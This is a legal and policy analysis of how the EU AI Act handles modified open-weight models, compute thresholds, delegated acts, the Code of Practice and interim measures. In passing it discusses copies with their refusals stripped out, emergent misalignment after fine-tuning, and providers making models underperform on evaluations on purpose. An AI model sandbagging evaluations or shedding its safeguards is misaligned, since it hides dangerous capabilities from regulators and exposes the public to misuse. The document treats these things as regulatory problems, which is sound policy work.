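The effects of less obvious changes are harder to foresee. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) say they know of no technique that would let a provider calculate how far a given amount of fine-tuning might shift a model's behaviour and allow for that before release. They doubt that one will appear soon. Hacker and Holweg add that even minimal fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model's behaviour changes significantly and unexpectedly.

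Hacker and Holweg also warn that a modifier could fine-tune a systemic-risk model on hate speech and leave nobody with a duty to assess the result. They overstate the gap in the original provider's duties, because Article 55 covers risks from a model's use and some hostile fine-tuning is foreseeable. They are right about open models below the systemic-risk tier, where neither the original provider nor the person who removes the refusals has to assess weapons or cyber risks.

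Regulators could require original developers to control what others do with their models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses duties to prevent fine-tuning above a compute threshold, or to refuse access to downstream developers who have broken the rules before. The original developer can do either only while customers fine-tune the model on its servers.

### Rules on AI systems built from the copy

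A person who builds a product from a modified model may have duties as the provider of an AI system. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve practices prohibited by Article 5, or fall under the transparency rules of Article 50, such as the requirement to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

Suppose a developer adds a chat window to a stripped model and publishes the program under an open licence. The prohibited practices do not include helping with weapons or hacking. Neither does the high-risk list, which mostly covers sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The developer must make sure that users know they are talking to a machine, but does not have to test what information the program can give them about nerve agents. If the developer charged for a closed version, the Article 2(12) exemption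 would no longer apply, but the program would still not be high-risk. Repealing Article 2(12) would therefore do very little to reduce dual-use risks.

The system rules matter more when someone puts a copy to a sensitive use. Hacker and Holweg explain that a company that uses a general chatbot to screen job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes general-purpose and agentic systems as particularly difficult cases because their intended purpose can be hard to discern. The provider's duties concern how well the system does its job, so an employer would have to check it for bias against applicants but not for knowledge of pathogens.

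For high-risk systems, the Act has a test for modifications that does not depend on compute. Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that this test does not directly apply to general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose.

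### Measuring how much a model has changed

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing the behaviour of the two models directly. Their preferred method gives each model a score in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

distance = |change in domain 1| + |change in domain 2| + |change in domain 3| + |change in domain 4|

If the distance exceeds a limit, the modified version could count as a new model. They don't specify the limit because they regard it as a policy choice.

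Their second method compares the two models' answers to individual questions and corrects for chance:

agreement = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of the questions and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.6. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every answer. This method is more sensitive to narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on which questions the testers choose.

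The first method would probably miss a copy with its refusals removed. The copy has the same knowledge and reasoning ability as the original, so its scores would hardly change, even though it now answers questions that the original refused. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and so its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest measuring tendencies too, but leave this for later work. The second method could detect the difference if the test included dangerous requests, but it works best with multiple-choice questions, and nobody had tested its extension to other kinds.

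The study also examines whether measures that are easier to obtain, such as compute or the amount of new data, can predict a change in behaviour. Some fine-tuning methods update only a small set of added parameters and need far less compute than full retraining. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose running experiments on each common method and setting a compute limit only if compute predicts the change. The European Commission set the limit in its Guidelines without publishing such experiments. It says the wider expert project informed the Guidelines, but the study does not represent its position.

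More recent work leaves the legal question open. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) proposes a standard way to document shifts in behaviour. In its worked example, a fine-tuned model recommended urgent medical care in 10.8% of cases, down from 29.0%. This is a serious change, but the paper's report template lets lawyers decide whether it is "substantial". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) also does not try to settle when a modification creates a new model.

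### A compute test or a risk test

The Commission argues for compute mainly because modifiers can estimate it before they start work, which gives them certainty. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) describes compute as the best available metric for legal certainty and benchmarks as still too immature, although that discussion is about which models count as general-purpose.

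The high threshold also protects small developers. A Commission spokesperson pointed out in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that many European businesses do not develop their own general-purpose models. If every fine-tune required a safety assessment, a five-person company that adapts an open model to answer questions about tax forms might give up.

Critics of the compute test want different things. BSA (2025), a software industry group, asked for a flexible, risk-based approach and proportionate rules for companies that build on others' models. It argued that a rigid threshold creates legal uncertainty, contrary to the Commission's intent, and may cover the wrong companies. BSA, like Hacker and Holweg, was responding to the draft, but the final rule still relies on compute.

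Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold and add "consequence scanning", a short, structured check for major new risks, to catch modifications that the threshold misses. A modifier whose change exceeded the threshold or failed the scan would become a provider. They reject treating every fine-tune as substantial until the modifier proves otherwise, because they think this would be too burdensome for small companies. A published copy that no longer refuses questions about making pathogens would presumably fail the scan, however little compute the change took.

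Their test identifies dangerous copies better, but it would not always lead to safety duties. Someone who stripped the refusals from a model below the upper tier might become a provider under a risk test, but would owe only a copyright policy and a summary of the new training data unless the Commission also designated the modified model.

The Commission could keep the one-third compute threshold for ordinary fine-tuning and add a separate criterion for changes that remove safeguards or add knowledge useful for weapons. The Commission already mentions systemic risk in its test, and the new criterion would not affect the tax-form company. It would work best against businesses that sell or promote copies of systemic-risk models with the safeguards removed. It would not cover a hobbyist who uploads such a copy outside any commercial activity.

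## Changing thresholds and annexes by delegated act

Four provisions of the AI Act let the Commission change the rules for general-purpose models by delegated act, without proposing a new law. They cover the thresholds for systemic risk, the criteria for designation, the methods for measuring compute and energy use, and the lists of documents that providers must keep.

### What each power can alter

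| Provision | What the Commission can change | What this could mean for open models |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51(3) | The classification thresholds, plus additional benchmarks and indicators | Moves whole groups of models into or out of the upper tier |
| Article 52(4) | The designation criteria in Annex XIII | Could give more weight to downloads or to dangerous skills |
| Article 53(5) | Methods for measuring and calculating what Annex XI requires, especially compute and energy use | Could make compute figures easier to check |
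| Article 53(6) | The documentation lists in Annexes XI and XII | Little, unless the model is in the upper tier |

Under Article 51(3), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. In its March 2025 questions and answers, the Commission said it could add thresholds as well as change the value of the present one.

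The word "shall" in Article 51(3) makes this a duty for the Commission, but the article sets no deadline. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had acted unlawfully by not adopting delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but the legislation in that case set a deadline. The legislators also set one in the Omnibus, which created a delegated power to limit overlapping duties for high-risk products. The amended EU AI Act requires the Commission to use that power by 2 August 2027. A government that wanted to force a new compute threshold would first have to prove that a change had become necessary.

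Article 52(4) allows the Commission to amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating" its criteria. The Commission could specify that the existing criterion on evaluations includes tests of hacking or laboratory skills. A completely new criterion, such as whether anyone can undo the release, would be harder to describe as an update.

The power over measurement methods addresses a weakness in the compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to verify them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, offers a partial remedy. It would require each provider to estimate its compute twice, once from its hardware use and once from the model's parameters and training text. Honest estimates can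 differ by a factor of two, but a more than tenfold gap would be evidence that the provider had broken the rules.

A delegated act could make this double estimate binding. But the power exists to help providers comply with Annex XI's documentation requirements, and providers of open-source models below the upper tier are exempt from those. The new method would therefore not apply to an open model whose provider claims it is just under the threshold, where an accurate figure matters most.

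The power to amend the documentation lists has the same limit. The Commission could amend Annex XI to require providers to document the results of any tests for weapons knowledge, including tests after fine-tuning. This would bind providers of open models in the upper tier and providers like Moonshot whose licences do not qualify for the exemption. It would probably not oblige anyone to run the tests.

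### The procedure in Article 97

Article 97 gives the Commission these powers for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on how it has used them at least nine months before the period ends, or by about the start of November 2028. The powers then renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends. Either institution can revoke a power at any time, but delegated acts already in force remain valid.

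Before it adopts a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by the member states, though it does not have to follow their advice. It usually also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment. After adoption, it sends the act to Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object, or six if either extends the period. The act can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

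Parliament and the Council can only accept or reject a delegated act as a whole. Rejecting it takes a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. If the Commission combined a higher threshold with a new cyber test, France and Germany could not keep the threshold and strike out the test. They would need many other governments to join them to block the act.

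### What only the legislature can decide

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows delegated acts to supplement or amend only "non-essential elements" of a law. The law itself must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Parliament and the Council cannot delegate decisions on the "essential elements of an area".

The leading case on what counts as essential is *Parliament v Council*, which the Court of Justice decided in September 2012. The Council had adopted rules for patrols at the EU's sea borders as a supplement to the existing border code. The rules let border guards stop, search and seize ships, and covered where to take people rescued at sea. Parliament argued that these were matters for legislation, and the Court annulled the rules, although it kept them in effect until the EU replaced them.

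The Court held that a provision is essential if adopting it requires political choices that are the legislature's responsibility, such as weighing conflicting interests. It also considered how seriously the rules interfered with fundamental rights. The classification must rest on objective factors that a court can review, so the legislature cannot make a provision non-essential merely by labelling it that way. The case concerned an older type of rule-making by the Commission and Council, but the same test applies under Article 290.

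A delegated act must also respect the essential elements of the law it supplements. In 2018 the General Court annulled the Commission's energy labelling rules for vacuum cleaners after a challenge by the manufacturer Dyson. The law required information about energy consumption in use. The Commission had the power to choose the test method, but it chose to test the machines with empty dust containers, which did not measure their consumption in use.

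The Commission clearly stays within these limits when it moves the compute threshold to follow technical progress, because Article 51(3) provides for that. The same is not true if it lowers the threshold so far that almost every general-purpose model exceeds it, because that would abolish the Act's two tiers, which were a political choice.

### Weapons tests, open release and the exemption

The Commission could probably add a test of cyber or weapons capabilities under Article 51(3), which allows it to supplement benchmarks. Recital 110 lists both among the systemic risks, so such a test would serve the Act's purpose. The difficulty is choosing the threshold score.

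A relative test would measure whether a model matches the most advanced models at, for example, building attacks on software. This fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, although a provider could still argue that the definition means overall ability. An absolute test would measure whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, regardless of what other models can do. This is better for public safety, but once closed models are far ahead, an open model could meet the absolute test without being close to the most advanced. The Commission would then be measuring something other than what Article 3(64) defines, as it did with the vacuum cleaners. An absolute test would be legally safer if Parliament and the Council changed the definition first.

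Passing a relative test might not be enough either. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that a model must have high-impact capabilities and also present a systemic risk under Article 3(65). The article defines this as a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale and results from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to interests such as public health and security. An open model with advanced hacking skills should easily meet this second condition, since anyone can copy it and build it into other software.

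The Commission could also treat open release as one indicator among several. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act recognises that systemic risk can come from a model's high-impact capabilities or from a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach. It also allows thresholds and benchmarks to take account of how many users a model may affect and how its provider will place it on the market, which can include publishing the weights.

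The Commission could also update the reach criterion in Annex XIII to count downloads and copies on other companies' servers. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, treats the number of people using a model as a possible key indicator and sets out how to measure and report it, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Updating the criterion would help the Commission designate popular open models, but it would do little about a model that only a few hundred people download, even if some of them want to build a weapon.

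A delegated act could not classify a model as a systemic risk solely because it is openly released. Publishing a small translation model does not make it as capable as the best models. The legislators also chose to give open-source models lighter duties, and treating every open release as a systemic risk would reverse that choice.

None of the four powers lets the Commission amend the open-source exemption itself, which is in Article 53(2). The Commission can only change which models benefit from it, because a model loses the exemption when it enters the upper tier and can regain it when it leaves.

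### The unfinished review of the threshold

In July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules.

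In a study published by the Joint Research Centre in October 2025, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reports that the note gave lower priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models and the method for estimating energy consumption. LexisNexis adds that it was uncertain whether this ruled those measures out for 2026.

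A review does not commit the Commission to a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that in April 2026 the Commission had still not promised one, although experts and governments had urged it to. He also reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months.

The threshold in Article 51 was still 10^25 in early September 2026. Parliament and the Council normally have at least three months to object to a delegated act, so one adopted after that date is very unlikely to have taken effect by the start of December. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has begun drafting an act to change the threshold.

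If the Commission raises the threshold before it updates Annex XIII, more open models will depend on individual designation while the criteria for designating them remain vague about dangerous capabilities.

### Three options and the models they would catch

The Commission could raise the threshold, lower it or add a capability test. The table covers a higher threshold of 10^26, a lower one of 3 × 10^24 and a cyber test with a pass mark at the level of the best models. The lower threshold is chosen to be just low enough to include DeepSeek-V3.

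| Open-weight model | Raised to 10^26 | Lowered to 3 × 10^24 | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Leaves the presumption | Stays in | Fails to qualify |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Stays out | Enters | Fails to qualify |
| Kimi K3 | Almost certainly out | Almost certainly in | Probably fails to qualify |
| GLM-5.3 | Depends on its training compute | Depends on its training compute | Could qualify |

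The cyber results for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 come from the tests described earlier, in which K3 clearly trailed the best closed models and GLM-5.3 had mixed results. The two older models are so far behind that they would miss any reasonable pass mark set at the frontier.

### Raising the threshold to 10^26

Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 38% of the proposed threshold. Erben and colleagues also give a more detailed estimate of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which accounts for some very long training texts, but both estimates are below the threshold. If that threshold were adopted, the Act would no longer presume that the model has high-impact capabilities, and in practice Meta would owe no safety duties for it unless the Commission designated the model.

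Meta released the model in 2024, so its transition period lasts until August 2027. If the higher threshold took effect before then, Meta might never have to carry out the Act's risk assessment for this model.

Leaving the upper tier could also restore the open-source exemption. Meta could not claim it immediately for Llama 3.1, because that model's licence has the same restriction on very large companies as Llama 4's, but it could if it reissued the model under Apache 2.0. A developer that had already released an equally large model under Apache 2.0 would regain the exemption as soon as the threshold rose.

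Losing Llama 3.1 from the upper tier would matter little for security, because many newer models outperform it. Losing Kimi K3 would be more serious. To reach 10^26 FLOP, Moonshot would have had to train it on about 300 trillion tokens if 2% of its parameters are active at a time, or about 110 trillion if 5.5% are. Erben and colleagues mention training on dozens of trillions of tokens, so K3 would almost certainly fall below the new threshold unless Moonshot used an enormous amount of compute on synthetic data or later training. K3 can take over a small simulated network by itself, yet it would no longer fall under the Act's presumption of high-impact capabilities.

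Erben and colleagues argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their projections for August 2026 ranged from a few dozen to hundreds of models above 10^25. They would use the threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that the AI Office can examine each one properly. They also argue that society adapts to new capabilities, for example by using other AI models for defence.

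The argument from capacity is reasonable for an office with a few dozen safety staff. The argument from adaptation depends on the kind of danger. Software companies can fix the flaws that a hacking model finds, although many users install updates late. Protecting a population against a new pathogen is much harder, so an older model with dangerous biological knowledge may remain dangerous for years.

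French and German companies would benefit too. If Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, Mistral could train it on up to 340 trillion tokens before reaching 10^26 FLOP, ten times as many as under the present threshold. This would save a European developer a costly risk assessment, but it would also free Moonshot from the same requirement.

Even 10^26 might not last. The compute used for the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that rate, it would have grown 64-fold in the three years after Parliament and the Council agreed on the threshold in December 2023:

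10^25 × 2^6 = 6.4 × 10^26

To keep the threshold up to date, Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing it twice a year. They also consider a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Developers would find this harder to plan around, and the leading laboratories could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. A threshold that follows the largest training runs would also keep rising as those runs grew, even though the open models that fell below it would be no less dangerous than before.

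Erben and colleagues ask whether the threshold should warn regulators about new capabilities or cover every model that has reached a given level of capability. Their recommendation suits the first aim. The second matters more for open models, because the danger comes from capabilities that closed models had months earlier and that anyone can now download. Erben and colleagues would deal with such models through other powers, such as designation, and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

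### Lowering the threshold

The best argument for a lower threshold comes from Article 51(3) of the Act, which lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to change the figure. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. DeepSeek-V3 is the obvious example. Erben and colleagues accept that efficiency gains support a lower threshold, but the governments named in Bertuzzi's 2025 report wanted to raise it.

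A threshold of 3 × 10^24 would only just include DeepSeek-V3, which is estimated at 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a provider in DeepSeek's position could honestly report a figure below the threshold. To cover such models reliably, the Commission would need a lower threshold, which would also include many more models that pose no particular danger.

Models covered only because of a lower threshold would take the AI Office's time away from the ones that matter. Small developers would face the full safety duties because of how much compute they had used, regardless of what their models could do. Erben and colleagues note that the Commission might have to exempt models from before a certain date to avoid covering large numbers of old ones. A legal objection is that the threshold must reflect the state of the art, and in late 2026 a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP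 is usually well behind it.

Even the lower threshold would miss some specialised models. ESM3, which generates proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. Its developer published only the smallest version's weights at launch in 2024. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it despite its low compute, partly because of its specialised inputs and outputs. The developer could reply that a protein model is not general-purpose, so no threshold in Chapter V would apply.

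A separate threshold for biology would be more precise than a lower one for all models. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Commission has not proposed a separate biology threshold, and one would not help with cyberattacks.

### Adding a capability test

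For the Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) developed a test of whether a model has high-impact capabilities, in *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*. A model first takes a set of benchmarks. The regulator then combines the results into one weighted average:

score = (weight 1 × result 1) + (weight 2 × result 2) + …

The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds what the results of many models have in common. A model has high-impact capabilities if its score reaches a threshold based on a reference model. The regulator can save work by ruling out models that do badly on individual benchmarks without running the remaining benchmarks.

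The choice of reference model largely determines which models are covered. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, as an example. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, so V3 would have a good chance of qualifying despite its low compute. If the Commission used the best closed model of late 2026, V3 would not qualify, and Kimi K3 probably wouldn't either. The Act refers to "the most advanced" models in the plural, which gives the Commission some room to choose a reference below the single best model, though it could hardly still choose GPT-4o.

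The benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, but not weapons or cyberattacks. They warn that coding tests would not help to assess biological capabilities. The Commission would therefore have to add dedicated tests and score them separately, because an average could hide a high score in biology. The Joint Research Centre has also published a study of safety benchmarks, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025).

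A dedicated cyber test need not be expensive. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest spending no more than about $1,000 to run each benchmark on a model of similar quality. Ten attempts by Opus 4.5 at AISI's simulated company network would cost about $850, not counting the work of building the simulation. A trial of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory would cost far more and take months, so a biology test would probably have to rely on written questions, which are weaker evidence of danger.

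Some in the industry also want capabilities to count. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute as an imperfect measure for now but asks for an optional test based on capabilities. *The Limits of Thresholds*, by the AI developer Cohere, also criticises the reliance on compute. An optional test would mostly help providers that want to leave the upper tier. To reduce dual-use risks, the Commission would have to make the test an additional way into that tier.

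Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum score, and they recommend updating the whole set every six months. In February 2026, OpenAI judged that one of their six benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, no longer measured coding ability well. Parliament and the Council can take six months just to scrutinise a delegated act, so the Commission could not realistically adopt a new one for every update. It could write the method and the pass mark into the act and let the AI Office choose the questions, but a court might object if the act left too much undecided.

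Providers may also make their models underperform on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest hidden questions to make this harder. If the model is open, the AI Office can also download the weights and retrain them to bring out suppressed skills.

The main objection to relying on a test alone is that the Commission may learn the result only after the weights are public. A provider can test a model only after training it, and could publish the weights during the two weeks it has to notify the Commission of the result. A test therefore cannot replace the compute threshold as an early warning.

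In one delegated act, the Commission could both raise the threshold to 10^26 and require models above 10^25 to be tested on cyber and biology benchmarks, with results available before any weights are published. The test would keep models like GLM-5.3 in the upper tier if they matched the best closed models in a dangerous field, while providers of harmless large models would be free of the safety duties. But Article 51(3) lets the Commission choose benchmarks for classification and does not expressly let it order providers to run them. Without such a duty, the AI Office would have to test the models itself, usually after release if they are open.

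## What codes, guidelines and implementing acts can add, and what needs an amendment

A delegated act can bring an open model into the upper tier, but it probably can't require the provider to finish its tests before publishing the weights. The Commission has to set detailed rules of that kind through a code of practice, guidelines, technical standards or an implementing act, all of which are easier to change than the AI Act itself. They differ mainly in how far they affect a developer that has not signed the Code of Practice, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai.

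| Instrument | Who changes it | A change that would affect open models | Effect on a provider that has not signed the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice (Article 56) | Experts and providers, with the AI Office's help | Full test results weeks before the weights become public | Indirect, as a yardstick for the provider's own measures |
| Guidelines (Article 96) | The Commission, after involving the AI Board | A risk test for people who modify models | Same as for signatories, but courts can disagree |
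| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | A method for testing fine-tuned copies | Voluntary, but the provider must show that any other method is adequate |
| Common rules (Article 56(9)) | The Commission, with a committee of member states | A deadline for test results | Binding |

### Revising the Code of Practice

Providers can rely on the Code to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.56*. A provider that breaks the Code does not automatically break the Act, but it loses its easiest way to show compliance.

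The Commission and the AI Board assessed the Code as adequate in August 2025. The old Article 56(6), reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also allowed the Commission to approve the Code by implementing act and give it "a general validity within the Union". The Act did not define that phrase. It probably meant that any provider in the EU could rely on the approved code but none had to follow it, since Article 53(4) allows other means of compliance. The Commission appears never to have used this power before the Omnibus abolished it. Moonshot could probably have ignored an approved code, as it can the present one.

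Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, although nobody can approve one any more. According to a recital to the Omnibus, providers can instead rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

The AI Office can encourage a revision of the Code at any time, and the Omnibus requires the Commission to keep evaluating whether the Code achieves its objectives. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* also suggests an ongoing review. It is unconfirmed whether a revision had begun by early December 2026.

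For open models, the most useful revision would require providers to submit the full Model Report, including tests of fine-tuned copies, at least 30 working days before the weights become public. This would give the AI Office time to read the results and, if necessary, prepare an order. The report is currently due on the day of release and can arrive up to 15 business days later.

However, the new deadline would bind only signatories that publish weights, such as Mistral. A European signatory would have to wait six weeks, while a Chinese competitor that had not signed the code could publish immediately. The Commission could ask the competitor why its own schedule was adequate, but could not fine it for missing the code's deadline.

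A stricter Code would also revive the objection in Verfassungsblog (2025) that the third draft demanded more than the Act does and that the drafting process conflicted with EU procedural rules. Companies can volunteer to do more than the law requires, so the first point matters mainly for non-signatories, which the Commission can fine only for breaching the Act.

### Rewriting the Guidelines

Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the Act and allows it to update them on its own initiative. The Commission must involve the AI Board but does not need a vote by the member states. Whether the Commission has started to revise the July 2025 Guidelines is unconfirmed.

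The Guidelines limit the Commission, although they do not bind providers or courts. In a 2005 judgment on a cartel of pipe manufacturers (*Dansk Rørindustri*), the Court of Justice held that an authority that publishes rules on how it will use its discretion may breach equal treatment or legitimate expectations if it departs from those rules. The Commission would therefore find it hard to fine someone whose modification stayed below the one-third compute threshold. It would first have to publish a new rule and apply it to later conduct.

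A new rule in the Guidelines could treat removing a model's safeguards as a significant change, however little compute the removal takes. Unlike a revised Code, which would bind only the companies that sign it, the rule would apply to all companies, because the Guidelines interpret the Act's terms. A company could still challenge the Commission's interpretation in court.

The Commission could do more by reading Article 51 differently. It could announce that, from a certain date, providers must notify it of models that match the most advanced ones on cyber tests, as well as those above the compute threshold. A model like GLM-5.3 might then enter the upper tier without a designation, even if its training compute was low. The Commission would have to name the tests and the pass mark, or small developers would not know whether the rule applied to them. It is also unresolved whether strength in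 one field is enough to place a model in the upper tier.

### Standards for testing altered copies

A harmonised standard is a technical document that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed under Article 40 to comply with the duties it covers. Following the Code does not create this presumption.

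A standard for testing fine-tuned copies could specify how much computing power testers use, what material they train on and how they check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. This would make results comparable. Without it, OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss and a Chinese developer's tests of its own model may be designed around very different attackers. Providers would not have to follow the standard, but those that followed neither it nor the Code would have to show that their own method was adequate.

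Standards take a long time to develop, and their late arrival was one reason the European Parliament and the Council gave for postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The new standards that the Omnibus requires the Commission to request also concern high-risk systems. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has begun work on a standard for general-purpose models.

A weak standard could also make matters worse, because a developer that followed it would be presumed to have met its duties even if the prescribed attack was unrealistically mild. Companies that publish open models would probably help to write the standard. If the standards bodies refuse a request or miss the deadline, the Commission can write "common specifications" by implementing act under Article 41. A provider that departs from these must show that its solution is at least equivalent.

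### Common rules under Article 56(9)

The Commission can bind every provider in the upper tier through common rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55. According to the *Article 56* page, it may adopt them if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The experts finished the Code in July 2025, so the Commission can now adopt common rules only if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate, which would mean reversing the Commission's own assessment.

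The Commission's stronger argument against the Code would be a specific defect, such as the rule that lets full test results arrive after the weights are public. It could also argue that the Code has failed because the developers of the most capable open models have not signed it, but a provider would answer that adequacy depends on a code's content, not on who signs it. The provider seems to have the better reading, because the test in the amended Article 56(6) is whether the Code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55.

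Common rules could make the 30-day deadline legally binding. Article 55 does not specify when a provider must finish its assessment, but a duty to mitigate the risks of placing a model on the market makes little sense unless the assessment comes first. A deadline for the results would therefore add detail to an existing duty. Requiring the Commission's permission to publish weights would create a new power and need an amendment.

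Rules adopted under Article 56(9) could not extend safety duties to models below the systemic-risk tier or change who counts as a modifier, because the article covers only how providers carry out existing duties. The committee of member states could also block the rules by a qualified majority.

Despite these limits, common rules are the only instrument in the table that could impose a testing deadline on Moonshot or Z.ai, provided their models are in the upper tier. To adopt them, the Commission would have to declare the Code inadequate after encouraging companies to sign it, and it could lose their cooperation as a result.

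### How far an implementing act can go

Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a law give the Commission implementing powers where the law needs uniform conditions for its implementation. In 2014, the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail that is necessary or appropriate for applying a law, but may not supplement or amend the law, even in non-essential parts. Parliament had challenged a Commission decision on EURES, the EU's job-placement network, and lost because the Court found that the Commission had only added detail.

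The Court again read implementing powers broadly in 2023. Fenix International, which runs OnlyFans, had challenged an EU implementing rule that presumed online platforms to be the sellers of their users' content for VAT purposes. The Court upheld the rule, holding that it only clarified the VAT directive.

It is harder to say whether the interim measures in Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 needed an amendment to the AI Act. The European Commission names Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act as the regulation's legal basis. Those articles allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluating models and for proceedings that may lead to a fine.

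Neither article mentions interim measures, nor does any other provision on general-purpose models. Article 93 provides for restrictions and recalls, but not for temporary orders based on preliminary evidence. None of the regulation's six recitals explains where the power comes from.

### The case against interim measures

The Commission's draft of 12 March 2026, open for comment until 9 April, already included the power. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked the Commission to delete the power. It argued that the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance rules grant such powers only for AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the law it implements.

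The text of the regulation supports this objection. Article 101(6) concerns proceedings, but Article 5(3) applies only before proceedings open. Those proceedings can end only in a fine or in closure of the case, so an order to keep a model off the market is not a provisional version of either. Parliament and the Council gave the Commission interim powers over online platforms in the text of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. They did not add such a power for models to the Omnibus, which they signed 12 days before the Commission adopted the regulation.

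CCIA Europe also warned that interim measures could affect many products built on a model and be technically unworkable, "especially for open-source models". That is true once people have downloaded the weights. But a provider can easily obey an order not to publish a model it hasn't yet released, and such an order would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one.

Finally, the association complained that providers would have no right to be heard. Article 94 already gives model providers that right, except in urgent cases. Interim measures always require urgency, so the Commission would usually hear the provider only after issuing the order. The association asked the Commission to add a "direct and immediate" risk as a condition, but the Commission did not.

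### The case for interim measures

Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, strongly supported the power. He argued that it follows the precautionary principle in EU law and that credible product safety rules need it, because failures in a model can spread quickly to the companies and people that use it. This is a good reason for the power to exist, but the precautionary principle guides how an authority uses the powers it already has and does not easily create a new one.

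Competition law offers a stronger argument. In Camera Care (1980), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures where its final decision would otherwise come too late to have any effect, even though the regulation then in force did not mention such measures. A decision to restrict an open model has the same problem if it comes after the weights are public.

In 1984 the Court also held that an interim measure must stay within what the final decision could order, and annulled an interim order that required Ford to resume supplying right-hand-drive cars to its German dealers. A temporary ban on publishing a model meets this test if the final decision is a restriction under Article 93, but not if it is a fine under Article 101, one of the two provisions the Commission named as its legal basis.

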